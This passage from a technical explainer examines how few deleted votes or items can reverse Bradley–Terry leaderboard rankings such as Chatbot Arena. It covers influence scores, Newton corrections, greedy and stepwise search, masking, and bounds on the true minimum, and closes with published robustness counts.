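Suppose one prompt in the three-model example collected three votes: A beat C, C beat B, and B beat C. The item's score is 0.111 + 0.100 − 0.012 = 0.199, and the predicted gap without it is −0.106. After refitting without the item, A has 8 wins and 1 loss against C, and B has 81 wins and 9 losses against C, so the actual gap is ln 8 − ln 9 = −0.118.

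On another prompt, A beat C once and B beat C twice. This item scores 0.111 − 0.024 = 0.087, slightly less than A's lead. Refitting without it leaves A with 8 wins to 1 and B with 80 to 10, which is a tie. Deleting only A's win would put B ahead, but deleting the item also removes two of B's wins. An analyst who picked items by their most influential vote would therefore overrate this one.

When a tie is stored as two rows, the sum of the rows' influences equals the result of the original formula with yₙ = ½. If a model with a 90 percent chance of winning ties, its residual is therefore 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4.

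Some leaderboards also give votes unequal weights. *Arena-Rank*, from LMArena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, describes ranking code with a reweighting feature meant to treat models with fewer votes fairly. Deleting a vote with a weight of 0.5 removes only half a vote, so the analyst should multiply its influence by 0.5 and use the same weights when computing XᵀVX. If the weights depend on how many votes each model has, deleting a vote also changes the weights of other votes. The influence formula holds those weights fixed, so the refit has to recalculate them.

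### The one-step Newton correction

The plain influence score uses the slope at full weight, but the slope changes as the vote loses weight, partly because the remaining votes constrain the scores less than the full set did. The one-step Newton correction accounts for this weaker constraint.

Newton's method solves an equation by repeatedly measuring how far the current answer is from balance and dividing by the slope. Here the analyst takes a single step from the original scores. With vote n deleted, the pulls of the remaining votes no longer sum to zero but to −xₙ(yₙ − pₙ). The deleted vote's share of the curvature also disappears, so XᵀVX becomes XᵀVX − pₙ(1 − pₙ)xₙxₙᵀ. A standard result in matrix algebra, the Sherman–Morrison identity, gives the inverse of the new matrix from the inverse of the old one. The result is:

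corrected influence = influence / (1 − hₙ)

hₙ = pₙ(1 − pₙ) xₙᵀ(XᵀVX)⁻¹xₙ

The quantity hₙ is the vote's *leverage*, which *Bayesian measures of leverage and influence* (2025) defines as the sensitivity of fitted values to changes in the outcome. In the three-model example, each vote between A and C has a leverage of 1/10, because the fitted chance that A wins is an average over ten votes. Each vote between B and C has a leverage of 1/92.

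Leverage does not depend on which two models the analyst is comparing, so the analyst can compute it once for all pairs. The calculation uses only three entries of a matrix the analyst has already inverted, so the corrected scores take only slightly more computation than the plain ones.

The table compares both predictions with the refit for each kind of deletion in the example.

| Vote deleted | Leverage | Plain prediction of change in A's lead | Corrected prediction | Refit |
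|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats C | 1/10 | −0.1111 | −0.1235 | −0.1178 |
| C beats A | 1/10 | +1.0000 | +1.1111 | Infinite |
| B beats C | 1/92 | +0.0122 | +0.0123 | +0.0123 |
| C beats B | 1/92 | −0.1000 | −0.1011 | −0.1054 |

The plain prediction is too small in every row. The correction always moves it in the right direction, but it overshoots for A's wins and makes up only about a fifth of the shortfall for B's losses. Both errors occur because the correction leaves the remaining votes' values of p(1 − p) unchanged, while a refit updates them. Deleting an A win brings A and C closer to an even match. This raises p(1 − p) for each remaining vote and makes A's score less sensitive to the deletion, so the score falls less than the correction predicts. Deleting a B loss makes B's matches against C more one-sided, which lowers p(1 − p), so B's score rises more than predicted.

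Near an even match, p(1 − p) hardly changes and the correction is much more accurate. For one of A's 50 wins in the 93 discordant items, the plain influence is 0.02000, the corrected influence is 0.02022 and the exact change is 0.02020.

According to *Influence Measures for GLM Logit*, in the documentation for the Python statistics library statsmodels, one-step approximations are usually accurate for small changes but underestimate large ones. Deleting A's only loss is an extreme case because it leaves A unbeaten. No finite score then fits A's record, but the corrected formula predicts a rise of only 1.11.

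### When leverage matters

The leverages of all the votes add up to the number of estimated scores, which is one fewer than the number of models, so the average leverage is (M − 1)/N for M models and N votes. In the example, ten votes at 1/10 and 92 at 1/92 add up to 2. In Huang and colleagues' main Chatbot Arena data set, with 64 models and 57,477 votes, the average is 0.0011, and the correction adds about 0.1 percent to a typical vote's influence. In their tennis data, with 10 players and 278 matches, the average is 0.032, and the correction adds about 3 percent.

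A few votes can have much higher leverage than the average. A model that has just joined a large leaderboard may have only ten votes, and each of them can have a leverage near 0.1 even if the site has collected a million votes on other models. The correction is most useful when one of the two models being compared has so few votes, or when only a few votes connect one group of models to the rest.

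In ordinary linear regression, leverage can be far more extreme. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, placed an outlier at (1,000,000, 1,000,000), far from the rest of their data. The fitted slope was 1.000, and removing the outlier changed it to −1.000. But the outlier had pulled the line so close to itself that its residual was tiny, which made its plain influence score tiny too. The plain method therefore chose a different point, whose removal left the slope at 0.999. When the scores accounted for leverage, the method chose the outlier and predicted the new slope correctly.

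This failure is less of a threat to Bradley–Terry rankings. The entries of X are only +1, −1 and 0, so no vote can lie far from the others. A vote has high leverage only when few other votes link the same models, and the analyst can check for this by counting votes per model and per pair.

An item with several votes needs a joint correction, because deleting it removes the curvature of all its votes at once. The analyst subtracts each vote's pₙ(1 − pₙ)xₙxₙᵀ from XᵀVX and solves for the change in the scores. For the prompt on which A beat C and B split two votes with C, this predicts a gap of −0.120, compared with −0.106 from the plain sum and −0.118 from the refit.

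Joint corrections are practical when the analyst already knows which votes will be deleted together, as with the votes on one item. They are harder to use in a search because the corrected effect of a set is not the sum of its members' effects, so sorting the scores no longer finds the best set under the approximation. Huang, Burt and colleagues therefore suggest correcting each data point separately and adding the results. Huang and colleagues offer this method as an option for rankings, alongside plain influence scores. The method corrects each vote for its own leverage but ignores how deleting one vote changes the influence of the others.

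## Removing items and confirming the reversal

Once every item has an influence score, the analyst can delete the items that most favour the leader and check the result. To test model A's lead over model B with a chosen number of deletions, the analyst follows six steps:

1. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the data and record the score gap.
2. Compute every item's influence score on that gap.
3. Sort the items from the largest positive score downwards.
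4. Remove the chosen number of items from the top of the list.
5. Refit the model on the remaining data.
6. Check the sign of the new gap. If it is negative, B now leads.

The same steps work for single votes. Huang and colleagues set the number of votes to remove in advance, as a fraction of the data. With a limit of 1 percent on their 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, they would remove the top 574 and refit. A reversal then shows that 574 deletions are enough, but not the smallest number that would be.

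### Finding the smallest count on the list

To estimate the smallest number of removals that would reverse a conclusion, Broderick and colleagues go down the sorted list and add up the predicted changes until the total is large enough. For a ranking, the sum of the influence scores must exceed the score gap. The analyst then refits without those items and tries nearby counts, because the estimate may be too high or too low.

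Suppose A has won 600 of 1,000 votes against B. The gap is ln(600/400), or 0.405, and each of A's wins has an influence of 1/600. The summed influence first exceeds the gap at the 244th win, so the predicted count is 244. Refitting without those wins gives a gap of −0.117, which confirms the reversal. The true minimum is 201, which leaves A with 399 wins to B's 400. The prediction is 43 too high because each deletion has a larger effect than the one before, while the influence scores stay at their initial values. Correcting for leverage doesn't change the predicted count.

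The analyst can find the smallest number of deletions that puts B ahead by bisection, testing the midpoint of the remaining range each time. A still leads after 122 deletions and after 183, but B leads after 213, so the number lies between 184 and 213. Bisection narrows it down to 201 in eight refits, while adding one deletion at a time would take 201 refits.

Bisection works only if each deletion narrows A's lead. This always holds when the list contains only wins by A and losses by B. In the circuit analogy, A has the highest voltage and B the lowest no matter which other votes remain, so deleting one of these votes can never help A. Deleting a vote between two other models may not narrow A's lead, because the vote's influence can change sign as the analyst removes other votes. The same is true of ties and items with several votes. If the list includes any of these, it is safer to try every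 number of deletions in turn.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues do this in their main test, raising the count by one each time on a fixed sorted list. For their stricter condition on confidence intervals, they skip the refit until the predicted changes are large enough, then stop at the first reversal they confirm by refitting. In the 600-to-400 example, this shortcut would return 244 because it never tests a smaller count. The error shrinks when the deletions are a small share of the votes that decide the gap. With 50 wins against 43, the predicted count of 8 is correct.

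### One-shot and stepwise removal

Researchers use "greedy" for two ways of choosing what to remove. The one-shot version computes the influence scores once and removes the top-ranked items. Huang and colleagues and Oyarhoseini and colleagues both use it in their main robustness checks. The stepwise version removes the top-ranked item, refits, recomputes the remaining scores and repeats. Huang, Burt and colleagues trace the stepwise approach to a 1980 book on regression by Belsley, Kuh and Welsch.

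A small example shows why recomputing the scores can help. Suppose A has 10 wins and 2 losses against C, while B has 31 wins and 10 losses against C. A's odds against C are 5 to 1 and B's are 3.1 to 1, so A leads by 0.478 in log-odds. Each of A's 10 wins has an influence of 0.1, and so does each of B's 10 losses. The one-shot list therefore starts with 20 tied votes, whose order may depend only on the order of rows in the file.

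If the first four votes on the list are two of A's wins and two of B's losses, deleting them leaves A with odds of 8 to 2 and B with odds of 31 to 8. A still leads, by 4 to 3.875, so the analyst needs a fifth deletion. The stepwise version avoids this extra deletion. After it removes one of A's wins, the remaining nine have an influence of 0.111 each, while B's losses stay at 0.1, so it keeps removing A's wins. After four deletions, A's odds are 6 to 2, or 3 to 1, and B leads with 3.1 to 1. Four is the minimum, and only a set of all A's wins or all B's losses achieves it.

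The stepwise version takes longer because it repeats the fitting and scoring for every item it removes. Removing 1 percent of the Chatbot Arena votes would take 574 rounds. If each round took a second, testing one pair of models would take about ten minutes, and testing the leader against all 63 rivals would take about ten hours. But the search can stop as soon as the order reverses, so finding a two-vote reversal takes only two rounds. A still slower variant replaces the influence scores with an exact refit for every candidate vote, which would require about 33 million refits for 574 removals.

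In *Most Influential Subset Selection*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches on a linear regression, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The stepwise version found sets with a larger average effect in all three, at every set size they tried. The logistic regression is the closest to a leaderboard because the Bradley–Terry model is also a logistic regression, but the researchers measured changes in a prediction for a test example, not in the gap between two scores. Huang, Burt and colleagues found that, of the methods they tested on linear regression, only a simple stepwise one never missed a small set that could change the conclusion.

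Hu and colleagues also explain why the stepwise version does better. Sometimes two data points each have a large effect when removed alone, but removing both has less effect than removing just one. A one-shot search picks both because it doesn't account for how they interact. The stepwise version recomputes the second point's score after removing the first, so it leaves the second point in. For a linear regression of this kind, Hu and colleagues prove that the stepwise version finds the best pair if that pair includes the most influential single point.

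Without that condition, the stepwise search can fail because it never puts a point back. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) gives an example with five points on a graph. The best three to remove are the leftmost three, whose removal makes the fitted line flat. None of them has the largest effect alone, a case of masking, so the search removes a different point first and can no longer reach the best set. The paper also gives an exact method for effects that can be written as a certain kind of ratio, such as a change in one regression coefficient, but Bradley–Terry score gaps generally can't be written this way.

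Huang and colleagues left stepwise removal of votes to future work because they only needed to show that removing a small set could change rankings. An analyst who wants the lowest count can run the search both with and without stepwise removal, then keep the smaller set that reverses the ordering when the model is refit.

### Testing the top-k set

To test the top-k set, the analyst repeats the procedure for up to k(M − k) pairs of one model inside the set and one outside, starting with the pair whose scores are closest. The analyst reuses the initial fit for every pair and recomputes only the influence scores. Huang and colleagues' test on 50,000 votes took under three minutes on a computer with an Apple M1 Pro processor and 16 GB of memory.

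The search covers votes between any two models, but every vote Huang and colleagues removed involved at least one of the two models that swapped places. For example, they changed the top five by removing three of the fifth-placed model's wins over the first-placed model.

The closest pair is a sensible place to start, but another pair may be easier to reverse. Suppose A leads B by 0.05 and D by 0.1, and all three have been compared only with C. If B has lost to C 5,000 times, moving B above A means deleting 244 of those losses. If D has lost to C only 10 times, deleting one loss raises D's score by ln(10/9), or 0.105, which is enough to pass A. The wider gap is easier to reverse because D has so few votes. On Chatbot Arena, the 29 deletions that changed the top three swapped the third-placed model with the sixth, not the fourth.

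An analyst who only needs to show that some deletion within a fixed limit changes the set can stop at the first reversal. Finding the smallest number of deletions requires testing the other pairs too. Oyarhoseini and colleagues test every pair with one deletion, then every pair with two, and so on, so they can find the smallest number even when it comes from a pair with a wide gap but few votes.

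Any such reversal changes the top-k set, but the model that enters may not be from the tested pair. If deletions push the third-placed model below the sixth without changing the order of the others, the fourth-placed model enters the top three. The analyst has to check the full refitted ranking to see which model has entered.

### Why the refit settles one answer but not the other

The refit is exact, so if B leads afterwards, removing that many items can reverse the order, however the analyst chose them. The confirmed count is therefore an upper limit on the true minimum. Broderick and colleagues make the same point about economic studies, where rerunning the analysis once can conclusively show that a result depends on a small part of the data.

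For each of nine data sets, Huang and colleagues selected a set of votes or matches whose removal was predicted to change first place. Refitting without the set confirmed the change in all nine, even where the set was larger than 1 percent of the data. This is evidence that predicted reversals are reliable, but it does not show whether the search missed any reversals.

The refit must follow the same rules as the original ranking, including the same weights and treatment of ties. The analyst should also check that the fitting software has converged. If the new gap is −0.00001 and the software computes scores only to the nearest 0.0001, the gap is too small to confirm a reversal.

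If A still leads after the refit, the analyst has shown only that removing that particular set does not reverse the ordering. For deletions of two votes on Chatbot Arena, it is one of 1.65 billion possible sets. Complete grids scored by accuracy are an exception, because the formula gives the true minimum number of items to remove.

A negative result should be reported as a failure to find a reversal, since one may still exist. When Huang and colleagues' procedure finds no reversal, its output is that the arena "was not found to be" non-robust. Oyarhoseini and colleagues write "robust" in their tables when they find no reversal within 5 percent of the data, which a reader could mistake for proof that none exists.

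### What to report

Published removal counts can differ even when two studies appear to use the same data. Huang and colleagues changed which model ranked first by removing 2 of 57,477 votes on Chatbot Arena and 18 of 10,501 on WebDev Arena, where people compare web pages built by AI models. For data sets of the same sizes from the same sources, Oyarhoseini and colleagues report 5 and 179 removals. If the data and ranking rules were identical, the lower counts are valid for both studies, and the search that produced the higher counts missed a smaller set.

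Huang and colleagues list the two Chatbot Arena votes they removed, numbers 5156 and 46592, so anyone with the same file can delete them and refit. But their paper is inconsistent about which of two GPT-4 models originally led. Deleting a model's losses can't lower its position relative to a rival, so the model that lost those two votes must have started second. Reporting both models' scores before and after the refit would have made this clear.

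A report of a deletion test should therefore record:

- the version of the data, any filtering, and the total number of items and votes;
- whether the analyst removed single votes or whole items;
- how the ranking treats ties between answers, along with any other weights or settings used in the fit;
- the conclusion tested, such as A above B, and whether an exact tie in the scores counts as a reversal, as it does for Oyarhoseini and colleagues;
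- the search method, and whether the count is the true minimum or only the smallest found;
- the identifiers of the removed items;
- the score gap before deletion and after the refit, with the names of the models in order each time;
- if no reversal occurred, the largest number of deletions tried.

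## Where the approximation errs and how to bound the true minimum

Analysts use approximations to choose which votes to delete, and a poor choice can push the deletion count above the true minimum. In the running example, model A answers 820 of 1,000 items correctly and model B answers 800. Putting B ahead takes 21 deletions, whether the models disagree on 360 items or on 30.

### Errors in the predicted gap

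Suppose the analyst treats each discordant item as a vote and fits a Bradley–Terry model to A and B alone. A has b wins and B has c. After k of A's wins have gone, the score gap is exactly:

true gap = ln((b − k) / c)

Each of A's wins has an influence score of 1/b, so adding up the influence scores gives:

linear prediction = ln(b / c) − k / b

Applying the joint Newton correction to all k votes gives, with n = b + c:

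Newton prediction = ln(b / c) − kn / (b(n − k))

The table shows how many deletions bring each of these gaps to zero. One more deletion than the true figure puts B ahead.

| | High disagreement (b = 190, c = 170) | Low disagreement (b = 25, c = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap before deletion | 0.111 | 1.609 |
| True gap reaches zero at | 20 | 20 |
| Linear prediction reaches zero at | 21.1 | 40.2 |
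| Newton prediction reaches zero at | 19.96 | 17.2 |

In the high-disagreement version, both predictions are good enough to use. In the low-disagreement version, the linear prediction is 40.2 deletions, but A has only 25 wins. The same prediction implies that A would still lead by 0.609 after losing all 25.

As in the 600-to-400 example, the linear prediction ignores that each deletion has a larger effect than the last. In the low-disagreement version, the 20th deletion takes A from six wins to five and lowers the gap by ln(6/5), or 0.182, but the linear prediction counts it as only 0.04. The linear prediction underestimates the total drop in the gap by roughly half the square of k/b, the share of A's wins deleted, as long as that share is small. Its accuracy can't be judged from the share of the whole benchmark deleted. Twenty items are 2 percent of the benchmark in both versions, but they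 are 80 percent of A's wins in the low-disagreement version and 11 percent in the other.

The Newton prediction errs in the other direction because it underestimates the curvature, which is the sum of p(1 − p) over the votes. The higher the curvature, the less the gap moves when a vote is removed. In the low-disagreement version, the 30 votes start with a curvature of 4.17, or 0.139 each. After 20 deletions, the Newton step still uses 0.139 for each of the ten remaining votes, for a total of 1.39. But those votes now split evenly, which raises the curvature to 0.25 each and makes the true total 2.5. The Newton step therefore moves the gap too far, while the linear prediction moves it too little because it keeps the original 4.17. In the high-disagreement version, the matches are close to even from the start, and the curvature is 89.7 in the linear prediction and 84.7 in the Newton step, compared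 with a true value of 85.0.

Correcting each vote for its own leverage and summing the results barely helps here, lowering the low-disagreement figure only from 40.2 to 38.9. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) recommend this correction in *Rescaled Influence Functions* because plain influence scores tend to underestimate the effect of removals, even in logistic regression, and especially when a model has about as many parameters as data points. In a follow-up, *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025), they also multiply the corrected sum by n/(n − k) to account for the smaller data set. Here, this lowers the figure to 16.9, close to the Newton step's 17.2. When they removed random training examples from a logistic regression that classified film reviews, this double correction and the Newton step were both much more accurate than the simpler methods.

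The follow-up also gives error rates for logistic regression on normally distributed data. With n data points, d parameters and the worst possible choice of k deletions, the Newton step's error grows like (k² + kd)/n², ignoring logarithmic factors. The distance between the Newton step and the plain prediction grows like (k² + √k·d^1.5)/n². The Newton step is much more accurate than the plain prediction when d is far larger than k, as when an analyst deletes two votes from a leaderboard of 64 models. When k is larger than d, both quantities grow with k², and the Newton step loses its clear advantage. Votes do not follow a normal distribution, so these rates are only a rough guide for leaderboards.

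### Scores that become infinite

Sometimes a deletion leaves a model with no finite score. Suppose A has beaten C 950 times and lost 50 times, while B has beaten C nine times and lost once. A leads B by ln 19 − ln 9, or 0.747. Deleting B's only loss leaves B with no finite score, because B then has only wins. That loss has an influence score of 1 on the gap, so the linear approximation predicts a gap of −0.253, a modest lead for B.

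The refit has no finite best score for B, because B is unbeaten and the likelihood keeps rising as B's score does. Fitting software will stop at some large number that depends on its settings. B then ranks first after one deletion, based on nine votes.

An analyst can detect these cases by drawing an arrow from the winner to the loser of every vote. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, explains that finite scores exist only if a path of arrows leads from every model to every other. C's win over B was the only arrow pointing to B, so deleting it left no path to B. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, it adds an arrow in each direction, so a single tie between B and C would have kept B's score finite.

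The analyst should repeat this check after every deletion. Requiring a minimum number of matches, such as the 20 that Huang and colleagues required of tennis players, makes infinite scores less likely but doesn't prevent them. A model with 500 wins and one loss meets that minimum but is still one deletion from an infinite score. For a search of up to k deletions, it is better to require more than k wins and more than k losses for each model. Even then, a group of models can end up with infinite scores. If the five best models have together lost only one vote to all the others, deleting that vote sends all five scores to infinity. A minimum-cut algorithm, a standard tool for networks, can find the smallest number of deletions that would break the condition anywhere on the leaderboard, and every refit with fewer deletions has finite scores.

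Another remedy is regularisation, which changes the fit so that finite scores always exist. In Yan's version, the analyst adds a small number of wins, ε, in both directions for every pair of models that have met. The choice of ε can decide the result of a deletion test, as it does after B's only loss has gone:

| ε | A's score | B's score | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.943 | 4.511 | B |
| 0.5 | 2.935 | 2.944 | B |
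| 1 | 2.926 | 2.303 | A |

The deletion count is 1 when ε is 0.5 and 443 when ε is 1, because the analyst must then also delete 442 of A's wins.

Yan criticises an earlier method that added ε to every pair, including pairs that had never met. In a four-competitor example, changing ε from 0.1 to 0.5 under that method swapped second and third place. Yan's version gave the same order for every ε tried from 0.001 to 2. Yan also states that this version never changes a ranking whose scores were already finite, but this can hold only if ε is small enough. In the earlier three-model example, where A beat C by 9 to 1 and B beat C by 82 to 10, any ε above one eighth puts B ahead of A before the analyst deletes anything. The analyst should therefore fix ε in advance, use it in both the original fit and the refit, and report it.

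### Masking

Even when scores are finite and predictions for single votes are accurate, a search can miss the best set because of *masking*, in which several votes have a large combined effect although none looks important alone. Suppose A beat C 10 to 5, C beat D 10 to 5, and D beat B 10 to 5, with no other votes. A's score is then 3 ln 2, or 2.079, higher than B's. Each of the 30 wins along this chain has an influence score of 0.1, so the linear approximation predicts that reversing the order of A and B requires removing 21 of them.

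A one-shot search needs 16 deletions if it happens to take wins from the three pairs in turn. But deleting nine of A's wins over C is enough, and no set of eight works. The nine deletions leave A with one win and five losses against C, and B ahead by 0.223. The ten wins over C mask one another because losing any one makes little difference while most of the others remain. A stepwise search avoids this problem by recomputing the scores after each deletion, so it keeps deleting from the same pair.

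In ordinary linear regression, masking can be more severe. Huang, Burt and colleagues built data sets in which removing at most about 1 percent of the points would change the sign of a fitted slope, then checked which search methods could find such a set. In one, 1,000 points followed a line sloping down, and ten points far to the right followed a higher line that also sloped down. The line fitted to all of them had a slope of 0.52, and removing the ten changed it to −0.99. When only one of the ten was removed, the other nine kept the slope positive. Plain influence scores and exact single-point effects both selected a mixture of outliers and ordinary points, and removing that mixture did not change the sign. Both stepwise methods picked exactly the ten outliers.

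In another data set, 1,000 points had almost no horizontal spread, so ten points off to one side determined the slope. Removing those ten changed the slope from 7.40 to −1.04. The researchers also found three real data sets on which at least one method failed. The table below includes the single extreme outlier described earlier. A method is listed as successful only if refitting without its chosen points changed the sign.

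| Data | Points to remove | Plain influence, one-shot | Exact single effects, one-shot | Plain influence, stepwise | Exact single effects, stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One extreme outlier | 1 of 1,001 | Failed | Found | Failed | Found |
| Ten outliers on a higher line | 10 of 1,010 | Failed | Failed | Found | Found |
| Ten outliers, little spread elsewhere | 10 of 1,010 | Failed | Failed | Found | Found |
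| Gene activity in mouse cells | 172 of 65,539 | Failed | Failed | Found | Found |
| House prices and pool size | 3 of 340 | Failed | Failed | Found | Found |
| Sparrow measurements | 1 of about 130 | Found | Found | Found | Found |

The researchers subsampled the house-price and sparrow data so that a few points would make up about 1 percent of the total.

Stepwise removal helped in every case with several outliers. Using exact single-point effects made a difference only in the case with a single outlier. On simulated data with 75,000 points and 50 variables, the one-shot search with plain scores took 0.03 seconds and the stepwise search with exact effects took 76 seconds.

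Huang, Burt and colleagues also tested two optimization methods designed for linear regression. NetApprox, by Ankur Moitra and Dhruv Rohatgi, missed only the sparrow outlier but took about an hour on the simulated data. *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Freund and Hopkins, 2023) uses integer programming, in which a solver must either keep or drop each point. With no starting solution, this method succeeded only on the house prices. When it started from the solution to an easier version of the problem, it failed only on the gene and sparrow data.

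Hu and colleagues explain masking through what they call amplification. If a linear regression contains c identical copies of a point, each with leverage h, removing all c has this many times the effect of removing one:

c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

Bradley–Terry data contain many duplicates, because the same two models are compared repeatedly with the same result. For nine of A's wins over C in the chain above, each with a leverage of 1/15, the linear regression formula gives 21 and the refits give 22, so the formula is a good approximation here.

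Amplification can also make a stepwise search fail. Hu and colleagues describe data with two clusters of identical points, one containing the most influential single point and the other having the larger effect as a group. The search starts in the wrong cluster and cannot recover. A theorem guarantees that a greedy search achieves at least 63 percent of the best possible effect if each removal matters less as the removed set grows. Amplification is the opposite, and Hu and colleagues doubt that any such guarantee applies. Huang, Burt and colleagues found no realistic data on which the stepwise search with exact effects failed, although both they and Moitra and Rohatgi constructed artificial data on which it does. The evidence from realistic data comes from linear regression, so it supports using stepwise removal on leaderboards but does not show that the resulting count is the minimum.

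### Upper bounds and lower bounds

A confirmed reversal, such as the two deletions that changed first place on Chatbot Arena, gives only an upper bound on the true minimum. A lower bound requires a proof that no smaller set reverses the ordering.

For very small sets, the analyst can get a lower bound by testing every possible deletion. Not every vote needs its own test, because two votes on the same pair of models with the same result are interchangeable in the fit. With 64 models, there are 2,016 pairs and three possible results for each, so there are at most 6,048 kinds of vote. Removing one vote of each kind in turn takes about six seconds at a thousand refits a second. If none of these removals changes first place, 2 is the true minimum.

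Ruling out every deletion of two votes takes up to 18.3 million refits, or about five hours, if the analyst groups identical votes, and 19 days otherwise. Ruling out every deletion of three would take more than a year even with grouping. Exhaustive search can therefore confirm a minimum of two or three, but it cannot show whether the 29 deletions that changed the top three are close to the minimum. Grouping also helps little when the unit is a whole item, because few items have identical sets of votes.

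### Certified methods for linear regression

Researchers have found better lower bounds for linear regression. Moitra and Rohatgi observed that the problem becomes much easier once the analyst fixes a candidate for the final coefficients. Finding the least data that must be removed for the regression to produce those coefficients is then a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem. Their method solves this program for each candidate in a grid. It allows partial deletions, such as 0.4 of a data point, so its ideal answer can never exceed the number of whole points required.

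The number of candidates grows very quickly with the number of variables. Moitra and Rohatgi also proved that this is partly unavoidable. As Huang, Burt and colleagues describe the result, finding the true minimum in general takes time that grows as the number of data points raised to a power proportional to the number of variables. Freund and Hopkins found that their integer programs often beat earlier methods on problems with a few variables, but with three or more variables it was still hard to prove that no small set exists.

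Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, produced the first useful lower bounds on the minimum number of deletions for data with hundreds of variables. They split the effect of deleting k points into the sum of those points' influence scores and the error in that sum, which arises because the deletion also changes the curvature. Sorting the scores gives the largest possible sum for any k points, and their algorithm computes a ceiling on the error that holds for every set of k points. If the largest sum plus the ceiling is too small to change the sign, no deletion of k points can change it.

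A basic version of this algorithm fails when the data contain categories, such as countries, because deleting all the points in a small category leaves its coefficient undetermined. A second version calculates the possible effect of deletions within each category and finds the worst way to divide k deletions among the categories.

They applied the second version to 14 regressions from three economic studies. One regression, from a study of whether democracies publish more accurate growth figures than dictatorships, had 3,895 data points and 209 variables. A stepwise search reversed the sign by removing 110 points, and the algorithm proved that at least 29 removals were necessary, so the true minimum lies between 29 and 110. For one regression in a study of cash transfers, with 4,543 data points, both bounds were 5, so the true minimum is 5. In all 14 cases, the upper bound was less than four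 times the lower bound. The wider gaps could mean that the searches missed smaller sets, that the proven lower bounds were too low, or both.

Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025) prove in *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* that a linear regression on independent samples is very likely to withstand the deletion of any small enough share of the data. They say that extreme outcomes or correlated samples can make a regression more sensitive. Votes have no extreme outcomes, since each is a win, a loss or a tie, but votes on the same item can be correlated. The theorem describes what is likely for data of a certain kind, so it cannot certify a count for one data set.

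None of these certified methods extends directly to Bradley–Terry rankings. Rubinstein and Hopkins' proof uses an exact formula for the effect of deleting any set of points from a linear regression. Logistic regression has no such formula, because p(1 − p) changes with the scores. They list logistic regression as a problem for future work.

Their follow-up on the Newton step provides part of what an extension would need, an upper bound on the step's error for one specified set of deletions. The bound requires that the curvature not fall too low near the predicted scores. In the high-disagreement version of the running example, the Newton step predicts a gap of −0.00023 after 20 deletions, and the theorem guarantees that the true gap, which is 0, is within about 0.00034 of that prediction. In the low-disagreement version, the theorem's condition fails, so there is no guarantee. A lower bound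 on the deletion count would need an error bound that covers all sets of a given size, and checking them one by one would bring back the original search problem.

Moitra and Rohatgi's approach could work for a leaderboard with very few models. Once the scores are fixed, the Bradley–Terry balance equation is linear in the vote weights, so finding the smallest partial deletion that produces those scores is again a linear program. A and B have equal scores at the point of reversal. With three models, the only remaining unknown is the distance from that shared score to C's, and an analyst could scan its possible values. With 64 models there are 62 unknowns, far too many to search on a grid.

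### An exact count for a related problem

Integer programming can find the true minimum directly when each dataset's effect on a ranking is known in advance. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) use it to find how many of a benchmark's datasets each model's developer would have to train on to put that model in first place. They assume that training on a dataset raises the model's score there to 100 percent and changes nothing else.

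The difficulty of the calculation depends on how the leaderboard combines scores across datasets. If it ranks models by mean score, the developer picks datasets in order of how much the model could improve on them, stopping once the model would catch the leader. If it ranks by median score, a direct formula gives the number of datasets on which the model must reach the best rival's median.

Two other rules compare the models on each dataset. Mean win rate takes the share of models that a model equals or beats on each dataset, then averages these shares. Under pairwise majority, the winner must do at least as well as each rival on at least half of the datasets. A dataset that helps against one rival may not help against another, so the developer must find one selection of datasets that works against all of them. Gordienko and colleagues write this as an integer program with a yes-or-no choice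 for each dataset and a condition for each rival. Such problems can be intractable in the worst case, but standard solvers found exact answers for both benchmarks in their study.

One was MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, with results for 22 models from the HELM evaluation project. The other was BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 reasoning tasks, with results for 4,507 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on Hugging Face. The table gives the number of datasets needed for the median model.

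| Ranking rule | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 of 57 (28%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 of 57 (40%) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 of 57 (51%) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 of 57 (78%) | 22 of 24 (92%) |

Mean win rate was the hardest rule to manipulate on both benchmarks. A few large gains can offset a deficit elsewhere under mean score, but under mean win rate the model has to overtake rivals on many datasets. The counts are high partly because the median model starts well below first place. By training on at most five datasets, 14 percent of the MMLU models could reach first place by mean score, but only about 1 percent of the BIG-Bench Hard models could.

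These counts concern adding training data, so they are not deletion counts. But the same kind of integer program gives the exact number of deletions needed to put B ahead of every rival on a complete grid. Each item is either kept or deleted, and the deletions must turn B's deficit against each rival into a lead of at least one correct answer. If B is two correct answers behind both A and C, three deletions are enough when A and C were both right on the same three items that B got wrong. If A and C were never both right on an item that B got wrong, B needs six deletions, three for each rival. A lower bound that Gordienko and colleagues prove for their problem also holds here. The total is at least the number of deletions needed to overtake the hardest single rival.

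## What the test has found on published leaderboards

Huang and colleagues tested whether deleting data could change first place in nine data sets, seven with votes on AI models and two with sports results. The table gives the smallest number of deletions they found for each.

| Data set | Judge | Deletions | Total | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
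| NBA basketball | None | 17 | 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Visitors | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | Visitors | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Visitors | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI | 40 | 2,400 | 1.67% |
| ATP tennis | None | 6 | 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

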